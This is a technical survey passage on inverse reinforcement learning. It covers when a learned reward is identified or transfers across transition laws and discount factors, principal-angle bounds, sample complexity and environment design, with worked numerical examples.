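The transition law can also stay the same while the discount factor changes. An expert with γ = 0 cares only about the immediate reward, so its choices determine f(s,a) − f(s,b). In the two-state example, this expert chooses each action half the time, so both actions have the same immediate reward. The log-odds of 0.9 for the expert with γ = 0.9 must then come entirely from the next state, so again v(1) − v(0) = 1.

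Rolland and colleagues prove that observing an expert under two different discount factors identifies the reward up to a constant if and only if the matrix with rows P(·|s,a) − P(·|s,a₀) has rank |S| − 1. This is the previous section's test for state-only rewards. Subtracting the equations for two actions in the same state shows that γ₀w₀ − γ₁w₁ has the same expected next-state value under every action. When the rank is |S| − 1, only constants have this property, so γ₀w₀ − γ₁w₁ is constant. Substituting this into either equation shows that w₀ − w₁ is also constant. Because the discount factors differ, w₀ and w₁ must then each be constant.

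Observing the expert under a second discount factor therefore removes the need to assume that the reward doesn't depend on the action, but the environment must still meet equally strict conditions. On the chequered floor, where the robot always alternates between colours, a bonus for white tiles doesn't affect the robot's choices at any discount factor. Rolland and colleagues' grid passes the test because an agent that walks into the edge stays where it is, which breaks the alternation.

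Cao and colleagues added a second discount factor to the numerical test in which one policy had failed to recover the reward. With discount factors of 0.95 and 0.25, all six starting points led to the true reward up to a constant. The remaining errors were about a tenth as large as with one policy, and Cao and colleagues attribute them to the optimiser. They also prove that two discount factors suffice for a one-dimensional linear system with Gaussian noise and a quadratic reward. (The action must shift the average next state, a condition that they leave unstated.)

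The learner has to know the discount factors, though, and people's patience is hard to observe. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) studies experts who share a reward but have unknown discount factors, and shows that not knowing these factors enlarges the set of feasible rewards. In the two-state example, experts with the true reward and discount factors of 0 and 0.9 have log-odds of 0 and 0.9 for action 1. Experts with discount factors of 0.45 and 0.9 have the same log-odds if they value state 1 at 2 and incur a penalty of 0.9 for action 1.

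### More environments, known features and estimated transition laws

If two environments do not narrow down the reward enough, a third may help. Each environment adds |S| unknown values and |S| × |A| equations, and the required rank for K environments is K|S| − 1. If the reward stays the same across environments, an extra one can shrink the set of rewards that fit the expert's behavior but cannot enlarge it.

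Known features can be combined with observations from several environments. In the earlier example, with weights θ₁ for being in state 1 and θ₂ for choosing action 1, one environment gave only the equation 0.9θ₁ + θ₂ = 0.9. The log-odds after the swap give a second equation, −0.9θ₁ + θ₂ = −0.9, so θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 0. For d linearly independent features, Rolland and colleagues extend the matrix with a block for the features. If no combination of the features is constant, the matrix must have rank 2|S| + d, and the learner then recovers the reward exactly. If some combination is constant, the required rank is one lower, and the learner recovers the reward only up to an additive constant.

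Estimated transition probabilities cause trouble because small errors can raise the rank. Two environments that are truly identical will look slightly different in any finite sample, and the estimated matrix may then pass the test. Rolland and colleagues replace the rank with σ, the second-smallest singular value of the estimated matrix. Let ε bound the error, in spectral norm, of each action's estimated transition matrix. The true matrix is certain to satisfy the condition if

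σ > ε √(2|A|) γ.

In the two-state example, the singular values are 2, 1.8, 0.2 and 0, so σ is 0.2 and ε must be below 0.11. The test can be much stricter than necessary. With equal discount factors, σ never exceeds (1 − γ)√(2|A|), so the test fails whenever ε is above (1 − γ)/γ, or about 0.01 for γ = 0.99. This limit comes from constant shifts of the two value functions and applies however different the environments are, so a failed test does not prove that the reward is unidentified. Separately, errors in the policies can greatly distort the recovered reward when the pair of environments only just satisfies the rank condition.

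### Variables that the expert cannot influence

Some ambiguities in the reward remain no matter how many environments we observe the expert in. Suppose a taxi driver's state consists of her location and the weather, which is either wet or dry, and we add 5 to every reward in wet weather. She can't affect the weather, so she expects the same total bonus whatever she does, and her choices stay the same. This is true in every city, whatever its weather patterns, so watching her in more cities reveals nothing about the bonus.

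Economists call a variable *exogenous* if its next value depends only on its current value, although it may affect everything else. Rolland and colleagues prove that if the state includes an exogenous variable, the reward cannot be identified up to a constant, however many experts are observed. At least one number in the reward remains undetermined for each value of the variable. If the variable is rain, for example, an observer can still learn whether it makes a driver prefer the tunnel to the bridge, but not whether she minds the rain itself. Stock prices, customer demand and productivity shocks are often modelled as exogenous, so the result applies to many models in economics and finance.

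The ambiguity is harmless as long as the agent can't control the variable, because the false bonus is then a shaping term in the new environment too. If the agent gains influence over the variable, the bonus can change its behavior. For example, if an agent with the learned reward can choose which city to work in, it may choose the wettest one because of a false bonus of 5 for rain.

### Transfer to one given environment

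Full identification of the reward is sometimes impossible, so Rolland and colleagues also consider when a learned reward gives the optimal policy in one particular new environment. Suppose the learner has watched experts in environments 0 and 1 and will use the reward only in environment 2. Every reward that fits both experts gives the optimal policy there if and only if watching a third expert in environment 2 would not narrow the set of fitting rewards any further. This condition holds when the rank of the matrix for all three environments, minus |S|, equals the rank of the matrix for environments 0 and 1 alone. Otherwise, some reward fits both experts but gives a suboptimal policy in environment 2.

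The learner needs the new transition law for this test but no demonstrations from the new environment. A looser rule is not enough. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes a 2022 result as proving that linearly independent transition matrices guarantee transfer without full identification. Any two different transition matrices are linearly independent because their rows sum to 1, so by that description any two distinct environments would be enough for transfer.

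Rolland and colleagues tested the condition on a grid with wind. After each move, the wind pushes the agent one more step in one of four directions, drawn anew each time. The state includes the wind's direction, giving 400 states. The agent can't affect the wind, so the reward is never fully identified. Adding experts with different wind distributions narrowed the set of possible rewards up to the fourth expert, but a fifth didn't narrow it further. The reward recovered from four experts then produced the optimal policy under a wind distribution that none of them had faced. Rolland and colleagues conjecture that four experts were enough because there are four wind directions. This is plausible, since any distribution over four directions is a weighted combination of four linearly independent ones.

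Their other test uses a standard model of corporate investment. A firm's state is its capital and its exogenous productivity, with 20 levels of each, and the firm chooses among 20 rates of investment. Two experts faced productivity shocks with standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.04, and the rank was 552, short of the 799 needed. Yet the condition for transfer held for a third environment with a standard deviation of 0.6, and the learned reward predicted the expert's behaviour there. The exogenous variable, which Rolland and colleagues give as the cause of the missing rank, explains only part of it. Of the shortfall of 247, the 20 levels of productivity account for 19. Another 19 come from potentials that depend only on capital, which responds to investment in the same way in both environments.

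Restricting the reward to three known features (sales, capital after depreciation, and investment) raised the rank of the extended matrix to 803, or 2 × 400 + 3. The learner, which was given the same features used to define the true reward, then recovered the true weights of 1, 1 and −1 exactly.

A reward learned from experts with two different discount factors transfers to a third under the same transition law if one action *commutes* with all the others, meaning that taking it before or after another action leads to the same distribution over states. An action that leaves the agent in place always commutes. The condition isn't necessary, since transfer to a third discount factor still worked in the windy grid, where the edges prevent the moves from commuting exactly. But transfer can fail without it, as Rolland and colleagues show with a three-state environment.

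### Is the reward the same in every environment?

These results all assume that the reward f(s,a) stays the same across environments. This is most plausible when one expert faces a change that affects only the consequences of actions, such as a closed road or a heavier load. Rolland and colleagues suggest watching a single expert in an environment that changes over time, such as a market. The assumption is less plausible for two different people, who may want different things. It can also fail for one person if the change affects her comfort as well as the consequences of her actions. For example, ice changes how a car responds to steering, but it may also make driving more stressful.

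Rewards for arriving in a state formally violate the assumption, because f(s,a) then depends on where the action leads. The violation is harmless if the reward depends only on the state reached. Suppose the expert in the two-state example receives a reward of 1 for arriving in state 1. Its log-odds for action 1 are 1 before the swap and −1 after it, and solving the equations gives a reward of 1.11 for being in state 1. Discounted by one step, this reward is 0.9 × 1.11 ≈ 1, so it leads to the right behaviour under any transition law. A penalty on one particular transition generally has no equivalent reward for being in a state.

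If the reward does change, the system of equations from the two policies may have no solution. When the rank condition holds, |S| × (|A| − 2) + 1 of the equations are left over as checks, as many as under the state-only assumption. The grid with 100 cells and 4 actions has 201 checks, but the two-state example has only one: the log-odds for action 1 must change by the same amount in both states. If action 1 acquires a penalty of 0.5 in state 0 after the swap, the two changes differ by 0.5, and no common reward fits. The learner has to test for this inconsistency, because a least-squares solver returns an answer even when the equations disagree.

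Some changes in the expert's reward or temperature between environments go undetected by every check. If state 1 is worth only 0.5 after the swap, the log-odds become −0.45 in both states. The equations then have a solution in which state 1 is worth 0.75 and action 1 earns a bonus of 0.225, although neither environment has such a bonus. The same error occurs if the reward stays the same but the expert's temperature doubles, because behaviour depends only on f/λ.

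The expert must also know the new transition law and have adjusted to it. Suppose the expert doesn't know about the swap and keeps taking action 1 with probability 0.711. As with the false deadline, the log-policy reward fits this behavior exactly. Because the rank condition holds, it is the only reward that does, up to a constant.

A third environment can expose many of these errors. If the first two have identified the reward up to a constant, the learner can predict the expert's policy in the third and compare the prediction with the expert's behaviour. But an expert who acts from habit also passes this test, because the log of the expert's policy, used as a reward, predicts the same action probabilities in every environment. If the expert's behaviour stays the same even though the actions lead to different states, the learner needs outside evidence that the expert noticed the change.

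## Learning from a finite number of demonstrations

The rank condition is a yes-or-no test that assumes exact policies. In practice, a learner estimates each action probability from a limited number of observed choices, so rewards that the exact policies would rule out can fit the data almost as well as the true reward. If the two environments differ only slightly in the way the condition tests, some of these rewards are useless in other environments.

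### A reward with the wrong sign

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show this with an example that has two states and two actions. The true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0, with γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, as in the earlier two-state example, but the transition laws are different. In environment 0, every action in every state leads to state 0 with probability 0.75. In environment 1, that probability is 0.25, except for action 0 in state 0, where it is 0.25 + β.

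In environment 0 the expert's choices make no difference, so it picks each action half the time. The same is true in state 1 of environment 1. The expert prefers action 1 only in state 0 of environment 1, and this preference is weak if β is small. At β = 0.01, it picks action 1 with probability 0.5023.

Suppose the learner returns the true reward with its sign reversed, so that state 1 is worth −1. In environment 0 the best policy for this reward still chooses evenly, so the first expert is exactly optimal for it. In environment 1 the best policy picks action 1 in state 0 with probability 0.4977 instead of 0.5023, and the second expert loses only about 0.0001 in discounted value. Yet the rank condition holds for every β above 0, so by this test the two policies identify the reward up to a constant.

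Under a third transition law, the mistake is expensive. In state 0, action 0 now stays there and action 1 leads to state 1, which the agent can never leave. In state 0, an agent with the true reward picks action 1 with probability 0.79, while an agent with the reversed reward picks it with probability 0.04. If both states are equally likely at the start, the transfer loss is about 4.81. (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour print this law with the states the other way round, which would give a loss of about 1.14. The figure of 4.81 matches the law described here.)

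With enough data, the learner could determine the sign, but the two candidate probabilities at β = 0.01 are less than half a percentage point apart. The learner needs about 200,000 observed choices in state 0 to put each one two standard errors from their midpoint. The expert must also follow the entropy-regularised model to the same precision. If some habit lowers the expert's probability of choosing action 1 in that state from 0.5023 to 0.4977, the reversed reward fits exactly, and more data only make the learner more certain of it.

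### Principal angles

The rank condition depends only on whether the shaping subspaces of the two environments share anything besides the constant functions. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour propose using principal angles to measure how far apart the subspaces are.

The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a vector in one subspace and a vector in the other. The second is the smallest angle between vectors perpendicular to the pair already chosen. Repeating this gives one angle per state, in increasing order up to at most 90°. The first angle is always zero because both subspaces contain the constants. The second is above zero exactly when the rank condition holds.

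The calculation takes three steps.

1. Find an orthonormal basis for the columns of E − γP₀ and another for the columns of E − γP₁. These are the matrices from the rank condition.
2. Multiply the transpose of the first basis by the second.
3. Compute the singular values of the product, which are the cosines of the principal angles.

The second angle is 0.37° in the example with β = 0.01 and 84° for the earlier pair of environments, in which the actions swap effects. The second-smallest singular value of the combined matrix is a poorer guide because constant shifts of the value functions keep it small. The orthonormal bases remove this effect.

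### Two sufficiently different experts

The first guarantee covers transfer to any transition law. Suppose that each of the two experts loses at most ε̂ under the learned reward, compared with the best policy for that reward. The transfer loss is then at most

ε̂ / (η σ sin²(θ₂/2)),

where θ₂ is the second principal angle. The constants η and σ convert between losses and distances. Two rewards that are close, once the best-fitting shaping term has been removed, lead to policies with a small loss, and η controls how small. In the other direction, σ controls how close two rewards must be if the loss is small.

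The proof is mostly geometric. Because the first expert is nearly optimal for the learned reward, that reward lies in a thin band around the first environment's feasible rewards. The second expert places it in another such band, and both bands contain the true reward. When the bands cross at a wide angle, their overlap is a small diamond, so the learned reward is close to the true one up to a constant. Narrowing the angle lengthens the diamond, so the learned reward can be farther from the true one. For bands of half-width w, the tip of the diamond is w/sin(θ₂/2) from its centre. Loss grows with the square of distance, which gives the sin² in the bound.

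| Pair of environments | Second principal angle | Amplification, 1/sin²(θ₂/2) |
|---|---|---|
| Example with β = 0.01 | 0.37° | 98,000 |
| Example with β = 0.1 | 3.8° | 900 |
| Example with β = 0.75 | 36° | 11 |
| Actions with swapped effects | 84° | 2.2 |

The angle is useful for comparing pairs of environments, but the bound is far too loose to certify a reward. For Shannon entropy, the constants include a factor of exp(2R/((1 − γ)λ)), where R is the largest absolute reward. Even for the swapped pair, with rewards between −1 and 1, the bound is about 3 × 10¹⁸ times ε̂. Most of this multiplier comes from allowing for the lowest action probability that any permitted reward could produce. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants are large and describe a worst case. The constants also grow as the temperature falls, since demonstrations from a nearly deterministic expert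 contain little information about the actions it avoids.

With more than two experts, the theorem uses the pair with the largest second angle. This can waste information, because three environments can identify the reward together even if no two of them do. In that case every pair has a second angle of zero, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

### One expert and a small change

With a single expert, the learned reward can contain any shaping term that the learner's reward class allows. The second guarantee limits the damage when the new transition law is close to the old one. If the expert loses at most ε̂ under the learned reward, the transfer loss is at most

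(2/η) × max(2ε̂/σ, D² sin²θ_max),

where θ_max is the largest principal angle between the old and new transition laws and D is the largest distance between two rewards in the class. (The losses here are discounted averages per step, the discounted total times 1 − γ.) The first term reflects imperfect fitting and remains even if the environment doesn't change. The second reflects leftover shaping. Tilting the shaping subspace by θ_max exposes at most D sin θ_max of it as real reward.

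The guarantee requires a limit on the rewards, because a feasible reward with a large enough potential can fail after even a tiny change in the environment. Without a limit, D is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

Transition laws that are close always have small principal angles between their shaping subspaces, but laws that are far apart can too. Suppose that every action leads to state 0 with probability 0.75 in one environment and 0.25 in another. Half of the probability has moved, but the two shaping subspaces are identical because the change adds the same constant to the shaping term for every state and action. The learner would gain no information from a second environment of this kind. The distance between transition laws can therefore show that a transfer is safe, but not that two training environments are different enough for the second to be informative.

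### The cost of fitting several experts

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also give an algorithm that finds one reward for which all K experts are nearly optimal. It follows the usual fitting procedure, except that each round it sums the differences between the experts' visits and the current policies' visits across all environments before updating the reward. If the updated reward falls outside the permitted class, the algorithm replaces it with the nearest permitted reward. It returns the average of the rewards from all rounds.

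With high probability, every expert loses at most ε̂ after a number of rounds proportional to K²/ε̂². Each expert must supply a number of trajectories proportional to K/ε̂², apart from a logarithmic factor. For two experts on a grid with 36 cells and 4 actions, the constants in the proof give 102,400 rounds and about 250,000 trajectories per expert for ε̂ = 0.1 and 95% confidence. A loss of 0.1 is an undemanding target because the analysis limits the sum of the absolute rewards to 1.

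Together with the first guarantee, this implies that more similar environments require more demonstrations. The permitted ε̂ is proportional to sin²(θ₂/2), so halving a small angle multiplies the required number of trajectories by 16. A learner who can choose where the expert demonstrates may therefore gain more by choosing environments with a larger θ₂ than by collecting more trajectories.

If the experts are not exactly optimal for a shared reward, their error adds to ε̂, and more demonstrations can't reduce that error. A narrow angle amplifies both this error and the sampling error.

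Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested the algorithm on a 6 × 6 grid where wind can push the agent one extra step. One expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind of the same strength. The wind acted on 1%, 10%, 50% or 100% of moves, and each expert supplied between 1,000 and 1,000,000 trajectories of 100 steps. The true rewards were random, with values of 1 or −1 for ten state-action pairs. The new environments had either a south wind, or no wind and rotated actions, so that each action did what another used to do.

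As stronger wind widened the second principal angle, the learned reward came closer to the true reward, up to a constant, and the transfer loss fell in both new environments. At small angles, the learned reward depended heavily on the initial guess. Even the smallest dataset averaged about 2,800 choices per cell from each expert, far more than most real demonstrations provide. Wind strength also changes the experts' task, so the test supports the theory but doesn't isolate the effect of the angle.

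### Which errors fall as 1/n?

The algorithm's guarantee implies that the experts' loss falls as 1/√n with n trajectories. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves a rate of 1/n for problems with a deadline and rewards that are weighted sums of known features. Cutting the loss tenfold then takes ten times as many trajectories instead of a hundred times as many. The squared error in the weights θ falls at the same rate, but only when measured as

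(θ̂ − θ)ᵀ H (θ̂ − θ),

where θ̂ holds the estimated weights and H is the curvature of the fitting objective. The curvature in a direction measures how strongly the expert's behaviour responds when the weights move that way. An error in a direction with high curvature visibly changes behaviour in the training environment, so the data correct it quickly. In a direction with low curvature, the squared error still falls as 1/n, but from a much higher starting point. In a direction with zero curvature it doesn't fall at all, because behaviour in the training environment is the same for every weight along it. These are exactly the directions that demonstrations can't identify. The theorem assumes that there are none, though its analysis also works if rewards that differ only in those directions count as the same.

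An estimate can converge at a fast rate and still need many demonstrations, as the example with β = 0.01 shows. Suppose the only unknown is w, the reward in state 1. The expert's log-odds for action 1 in state 0 are about 0.009w, so after n observed choices there, the squared error in w is about 49,000/n. The learner therefore needs around 200,000 choices to be sure of the sign of w.

For transfer, what matters is whether the directions with low curvature in the old environment have high curvature in the new one. Standard large-sample theory gives an estimate. If the model is correct and transitions are deterministic, the expected transfer loss is approximately

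λ tr(H_new H_old⁻¹) / (2n),

where H_old and H_new are the curvatures in the two environments and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. If the environment doesn't change, this is λd/(2n) for d features. In the example, the corresponding figure for the third law is roughly 3,000/n. The approximation holds only when n is large enough to make the error in the weights small.

Similarly, the theorem's fast rate begins only after a minimum number of trajectories, and this number increases as the lowest curvature decreases. Unlike the earlier guarantees, the theorem doesn't require every policy to visit every state. If no reward in the class fits the expert, the estimate still converges at the fast rate, but to the best approximation in the class instead of the true reward.

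With correct features and deterministic transitions, no method can achieve an error of lower order than λd/n, even if it knows roughly where the true weights are. Random transitions can make the standard procedure's error larger, because chance outcomes add noise to the expert's feature totals. Maximising the likelihood of the expert's actions might avoid some of this noise, but with a finite sample and random transitions it is no longer equivalent to matching features, and its objective can have several local optima. It remains open whether a practical algorithm can achieve the lowest possible error when transitions are random. *Fast Rates* contains no experiments.

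### Solving the old and new environments together

Sampling error also matters after the learner has chosen how to resolve the shaping ambiguity. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner with expert demonstrations from the old environment and recordings from the new one that include neither rewards nor expert behaviour. They resolve the ambiguity by assuming that the average reward of a chosen anchor policy is known in every state. This generalises the assumption that one action's reward is known. Their method can't correct a wrong anchor.

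The usual modular approach first estimates the reward from the old environment, then treats the estimate as correct when planning in the new one. In the first stage, the learner estimates the old transition law from a sample, so the equation it tries to solve is slightly wrong. It may also fail to solve that equation fully, for instance because training stopped early. The *source residual* is the amount by which the fitted function fails to satisfy the equation. The modular approach carries the residual's effect into the new environment as an error in the reward.

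The coupled approach solves the equations of both environments as a single problem. Near the solution, this is equivalent to using the residual to correct the reward. Suppose the old environment's equation is q = 1 + 0.9q, whose solution is 10, but training stopped at 9. The right-hand side is 9.1, leaving a residual of 0.1. Dividing this by 1 − 0.9 gives 1, the difference between 9 and the solution. The full method makes the same correction for all states and actions at once.

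The coupled approach therefore removes the leading effect of the source residual, but errors from estimating the two transition laws remain because the correction uses the estimated old law. If a problem is small and the data cover every state and action, a learner could also eliminate the residual by solving the old environment's equation exactly as a linear system, so coupling should help most when that is impossible.

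Hao and colleagues require three kinds of coverage for the coupled method.

- The recordings from the new environment must cover the states and actions that the optimal policy reaches there.
- The demonstrations must cover what the anchor policy would reach in the old environment, so the expert must take the anchor's actions often enough. If the anchor is "no treatment" and doctors almost always treat, the data say little about it.
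- The demonstrations must also cover the states and actions that the new environment's optimal policy reaches. If that policy spends 10% of its time on a state-action pair that makes up 0.1% of the demonstrations, the ratio is 100, and the error bound grows with this ratio.

The modular guarantee has its own coverage conditions, including that the demonstrations cover the recordings from the new environment. Under both guarantees, the squared error in the estimated values falls as 1/√n, so coupling helps by removing an error term, not by improving the guaranteed rate.

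Hao and colleagues compared the methods on a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 patient states and 8 treatment combinations. The new environment differed from the old one in patient dynamics, discount factor and temperature. The learners had 25,000 recorded episodes from the new environment and between 2,500 and 12,500 expert episodes from the old one. Coupling helped most with the fewest expert episodes. The table gives the results for 2,500 expert episodes, averaged over 10 datasets with 10 training runs each. Regret is the transfer loss of the resulting policy.

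| Temperature in the new environment | Squared error in state values, modular | Squared error in state values, coupled | Regret, modular | Regret, coupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83.38 | 6.74 | 0.171 | 0.168 |
| 0.2 | 72.77 | 6.33 | 0.0595 | 0.0570 |
| 0.4 | 22.60 | 2.87 | 0.0554 | 0.0546 |

The coupled method cut the error in state values by 87% to 92%, but it cut regret by only 1% to 4%. The modular values were badly wrong, yet they ranked the treatments almost as well as the coupled values did. A policy depends on the differences between actions in the same state, so an error shared by all of them doesn't affect it. Coupling is therefore valuable for predicting how well a policy will perform, but these results give less reason to use it just to choose treatments.

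At the lowest temperature, a variant that started from the modular solution and learned a joint correction had a squared reward error of 18.6, compared with 5.6 for the modular method. Its regret was still slightly lower, at 0.168, so reward error is a poor substitute for transfer loss.

### Checks before deployment

A learner who doesn't know the true reward can still check for the conditions that make a large transfer loss likely.

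The first check is whether the data separate the true reward from its alternatives by a clear margin. With two training environments, the relevant number is the second principal angle. For a state-only reward, it is the second-smallest singular value of the matrix of differences between the actions' transition probabilities. For known features, it is the smallest angle between the feature rewards and the shaping terms, leaving out constants. Errors in the estimated transition laws can make an angle look larger than it is. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour bound the error in its sine by

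(γ/(1 − γ)) √(|S|/|A|) × (sum of the two laws' estimation errors in spectral norm).

In the example with β = 0.01, the sine is 0.0064 and the multiplier is 9, so the estimation errors must total less than about 0.0007 before the learner can be certain that the angle isn't zero. If the new transition law is known, the curvature formula is more informative than the angle, because it leaves out uncertain directions that don't matter under that law.

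The second check is coverage, which involves training a policy on the learned reward in the new environment, recording the states it visits, and counting how often the demonstrations include each action in those states. Actions need their own counts because an action that was bad in the old environment may be the right one in the new environment. If the expert took one of two actions 3 times in 1,000 visits to a state, the standard error of its log-odds is 0.58, so the estimated difference in value between the two actions has a standard error of 0.58λ. If the expert never took the action, the data put no lower limit on its value, and any value the learner assigns comes from the reward class or the fitting method.

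The third check is how much behaviour varies among rewards that fit almost equally well. Refits can all share the same error, even on resampled demonstrations, so a stronger test deliberately looks for disagreement:

1. Find the direction in reward space that the training data constrain least, such as the one belonging to the smallest nonzero principal angle.
2. Move the learned reward along it, both ways, until the fit becomes noticeably worse. For one uncertain direction, a drop of 1.92 in the total log-likelihood marks the usual 95% limit.
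3. Train a policy on each of the resulting rewards in the new environment.
4. Score every policy by every reward. The largest loss in this table estimates how much the choice among them could cost.

In the example with 1,000 observed choices in state 0, reversing the sign of the reward lowers the expected log-likelihood by only about 0.04, so this test rules out neither version. But under the third transition law, an agent with one version leaves state 0 with probability 0.79 at each step, while an agent with the other leaves with probability 0.04.

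## Choosing the environments in which the expert demonstrates

In the example where two experts left the sign of the reward in doubt, the learner needed about 200,000 observed choices to determine it. Under the third transition law in that example, one choice would almost be enough, because an expert with the true reward is about 20 times as likely to leave state 0 as an expert with the reversed reward. A learner who can choose where the expert works next should therefore look for environments in which the rewards not yet ruled out would lead to different behaviour.

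Choosing the environments makes sense when changing an environment takes less effort than collecting a demonstration. A robotics laboratory, for example, can easily move an object or change its weight, but it needs a skilled operator for every recording.

### Free choice of the transition law

The learner has the most power when it can impose any transition law on a fixed set of states and actions. Amin and Singh (2016) show in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that it then needs very few environments. They assume that the expert is optimal without entropy regularisation, that its reward depends only on the state, and that the learner sees the expert's whole policy in each environment. Their method uses only two actions.

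1. Find the best and the worst state. Group the states into pairs and build an environment where action 1 stays in the current state and action 2 moves to the other state of the pair. The expert's choice shows which of the two is worth more. One environment tests all the pairs at once, so each round halves the number of candidates, as in a knockout tournament. A similar tournament finds the worst state.
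2. Make the best and worst states impossible to leave. In every other state s, action 2 now stays in s forever, while action 1 is a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. If the expert gambles, s is worth no more than the gamble. Raise or lower α by halving the remaining interval, for all states at once, until the expert is close to indifferent.

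If the worst state is worth 0 and the best is worth 1, then s is worth 1 − α at the point of indifference. With 1,000 states and a tolerance of 0.01, the two tournaments take 10 environments each and the halving takes 7, for a total of 27. The number of environments grows as log(d/ε) for d states and a tolerance of ε.

The repeated halving is necessary because an optimal expert's choices, unlike an entropy-regularised expert's action probabilities, don't show how strong a preference is. Doubling every reward leaves the optimal expert's choices unchanged, so no experiment can determine the reward's scale. No experiment can rule out a constant reward either, so Amin and Singh's guarantee doesn't cover experts whose reward is constant.

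The learner therefore recovers the reward up to a positive scale factor and an additive constant. This is enough for an agent that only maximises the learned reward. An agent that also receives an entropy bonus needs to know the scale, because the scale determines how much it should randomise.

An experimenter who can only move the walls of a maze can't build these gambles. Amin and Singh propose a greedy rule for choosing from a restricted set of environments. Each observed policy rules out some rewards, leaving a region of rewards that still fit. For each available environment, the learner computes how much of this region the least informative possible policy would remove, then chooses the environment where that amount is largest. If the best strategy can guarantee a certain reduction with n environments, the greedy rule comes within ε of that reduction after n ln(V/ε) environments, where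 V is a bound on the region's initial volume. The proof uses the fact that an observation never removes more from a smaller region than from a larger one that contains it.

Amin and Singh tested an approximate version in mazes of 10 × 10 cells, where one cell was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth 0. After 25 mazes, the largest error in any cell averaged 0.27 with the greedy rule and 0.97 with the better of two random rules. The greedy rule reached 0.97 after 16 mazes. With a single maze, the best result had an error above 5. An error of 0.97 is almost as large as the rewards of 1, so the random mazes did not reliably distinguish those cells from empty ones.

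### Choosing the environment with the most to lose

Shrinking the set of rewards that fit the demonstrations is not always useful, because some of them may differ only in ways that never affect behaviour. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2024) instead chooses the environment where acting on the learner's current belief about the reward could lead to the largest loss. This belief is a probability distribution over rewards that depend only on the state. The method repeats four steps.

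1. In each available environment, find the policy that is optimal for the average reward under the belief. This policy has the lowest expected regret, because ordinary value is linear in the reward.
2. For each reward that the belief considers possible, compute how far this policy falls short of the best policy for that reward. Average the shortfalls, weighted by the probabilities of the rewards.
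3. Observe the expert in the environment where this average is largest.
4. Update the belief with the new demonstrations.

In an example from their conference slides, Kleine Buening and colleagues consider two possible rewards with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7 and a discount factor of 0.9. In one maze, the same six-step route is best under both rewards, so the regret is zero and a demonstration there would not help. In another maze, the route that is best for the average reward earns nothing if the less likely reward is true, although a twelve-step route would then have earned 0.9¹². The expected regret is 0.3 × 0.9¹², or about 0.085, so the learner chooses the second maze. (The slides give 0.06, which doesn't match their formula.)

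If the largest regret falls to zero, the average reward gives an optimal policy in every available environment, even if the learner still does not know the true reward.

For small problems, Kleine Buening and colleagues compute the belief with Bayesian inference. They model an expert who chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp(cQ(s,a)), where c sets how reliably the expert picks the best action and Q is computed as if all later actions were optimal, with no entropy term. The entropy-regularised expert's Q instead includes the randomness of its later actions. For large problems, they extend AIRL to several environments by fitting one shared state-only reward and a separate shaping term for each environment. The belief is then just a collection of rewards, each fitted to a single environment.

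The small-scale test used a maze with three goals and several strips of lava. In a fixed maze, the expert always goes to the nearest goal, so its demonstrations reveal nothing about the other two. With environment design, each new maze led the expert to a goal that the learner had not yet found. After three mazes with two demonstrations each, the learner had located all three goals and most of the lava, while three random mazes did not reveal all the goals.

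The evidence from larger problems is weaker. Kleine Buening and colleagues gave each method 50 demonstrations and tested the learned rewards in new environments. The table shows the scores with standard errors, on a scale where 0 is a random policy's score and 100 is the expert's.

| Task | AIRL, designed choice | AIRL, random choice | AIRL, one environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 ± 2 | 53 ± 12 | 52 ± 7 |
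| Hopper | 52 ± 4 | 56 ± 4 | 34 ± 4 |
| Half-cheetah | 35 ± 13 | 40 ± 11 | 16 ± 7 |
| Swimmer | 69 ± 12 | 53 ± 5 | 44 ± 8 |

On the hopper and the half-cheetah, random choice did about as well as environment design, so the gain over using a single environment came from the variety of environments. Environment design averaged higher on the other two tasks, but by no more than 1.5 standard errors. On the swimmer, a copied policy scored 130, so the task did not require a learned reward. Environment design also takes a lot of computation, because the number of policies it trains grows with the square of the number of rounds.

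### Curvature as a measure of information

Environment design has no guarantee on how many demonstrations it needs, but Villin and colleagues provide one for entropy-regularised experts with a deadline and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. In each round, the learner chooses an environment from a finite set with known transition laws.

Their measure of information is the curvature H from the previous section, which is also the curvature of the expert's optimal value as a function of the reward weights. When the expert makes a single choice between two actions, picking one with probability p, the curvature with respect to the difference in reward is p(1 − p)/λ. This is about 25 times as large at p = 0.5 as at p = 0.99, so an expert who chooses both actions equally often is much more informative than one who almost always chooses the same action.

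When the transitions are deterministic and the starting state is fixed, the curvature is the covariance of the feature totals across the expert's paths, divided by λ. If the transitions are random, this covariance also includes variation caused by those transitions, so the learner has to count only the part of each total that comes from the expert's choices.

Write H_P for the curvature in environment P and H_k for the sum of the curvatures in the k environments chosen so far. The information gain of P is

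g(P) = max over v of (vᵀ H_P v) / (vᵀ H_k v),

where v runs over the directions in which at least one available environment reveals something about the weights. The gain is large if P is informative in a direction where the learner has little information. The same number also limits the transfer loss, which can be large when P has high curvature in directions where H_k is small. Villin and colleagues prove that, once the learner has enough data, the loss in P is at most a constant times g(P)β², where β is the radius of the confidence region for the weights and is the same for every environment. The environment with the largest gain therefore has the weakest guarantee, and a demonstration there improves it most.

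The curvatures depend on the true weights, which the learner doesn't know, so the method begins with a warm-up.

1. Observe the expert in each environment in turn, a schedule called round-robin, until the estimated weights are reliable.
2. Fit the weights to all the demonstrations. When using data from an environment, ignore the directions that it can't reveal, so that sampling noise doesn't shift the estimate along them.
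3. Compute the curvature of every available environment at the estimated weights, and from it the gains.
4. Observe the expert in the environment with the largest gain, then return to step 2.

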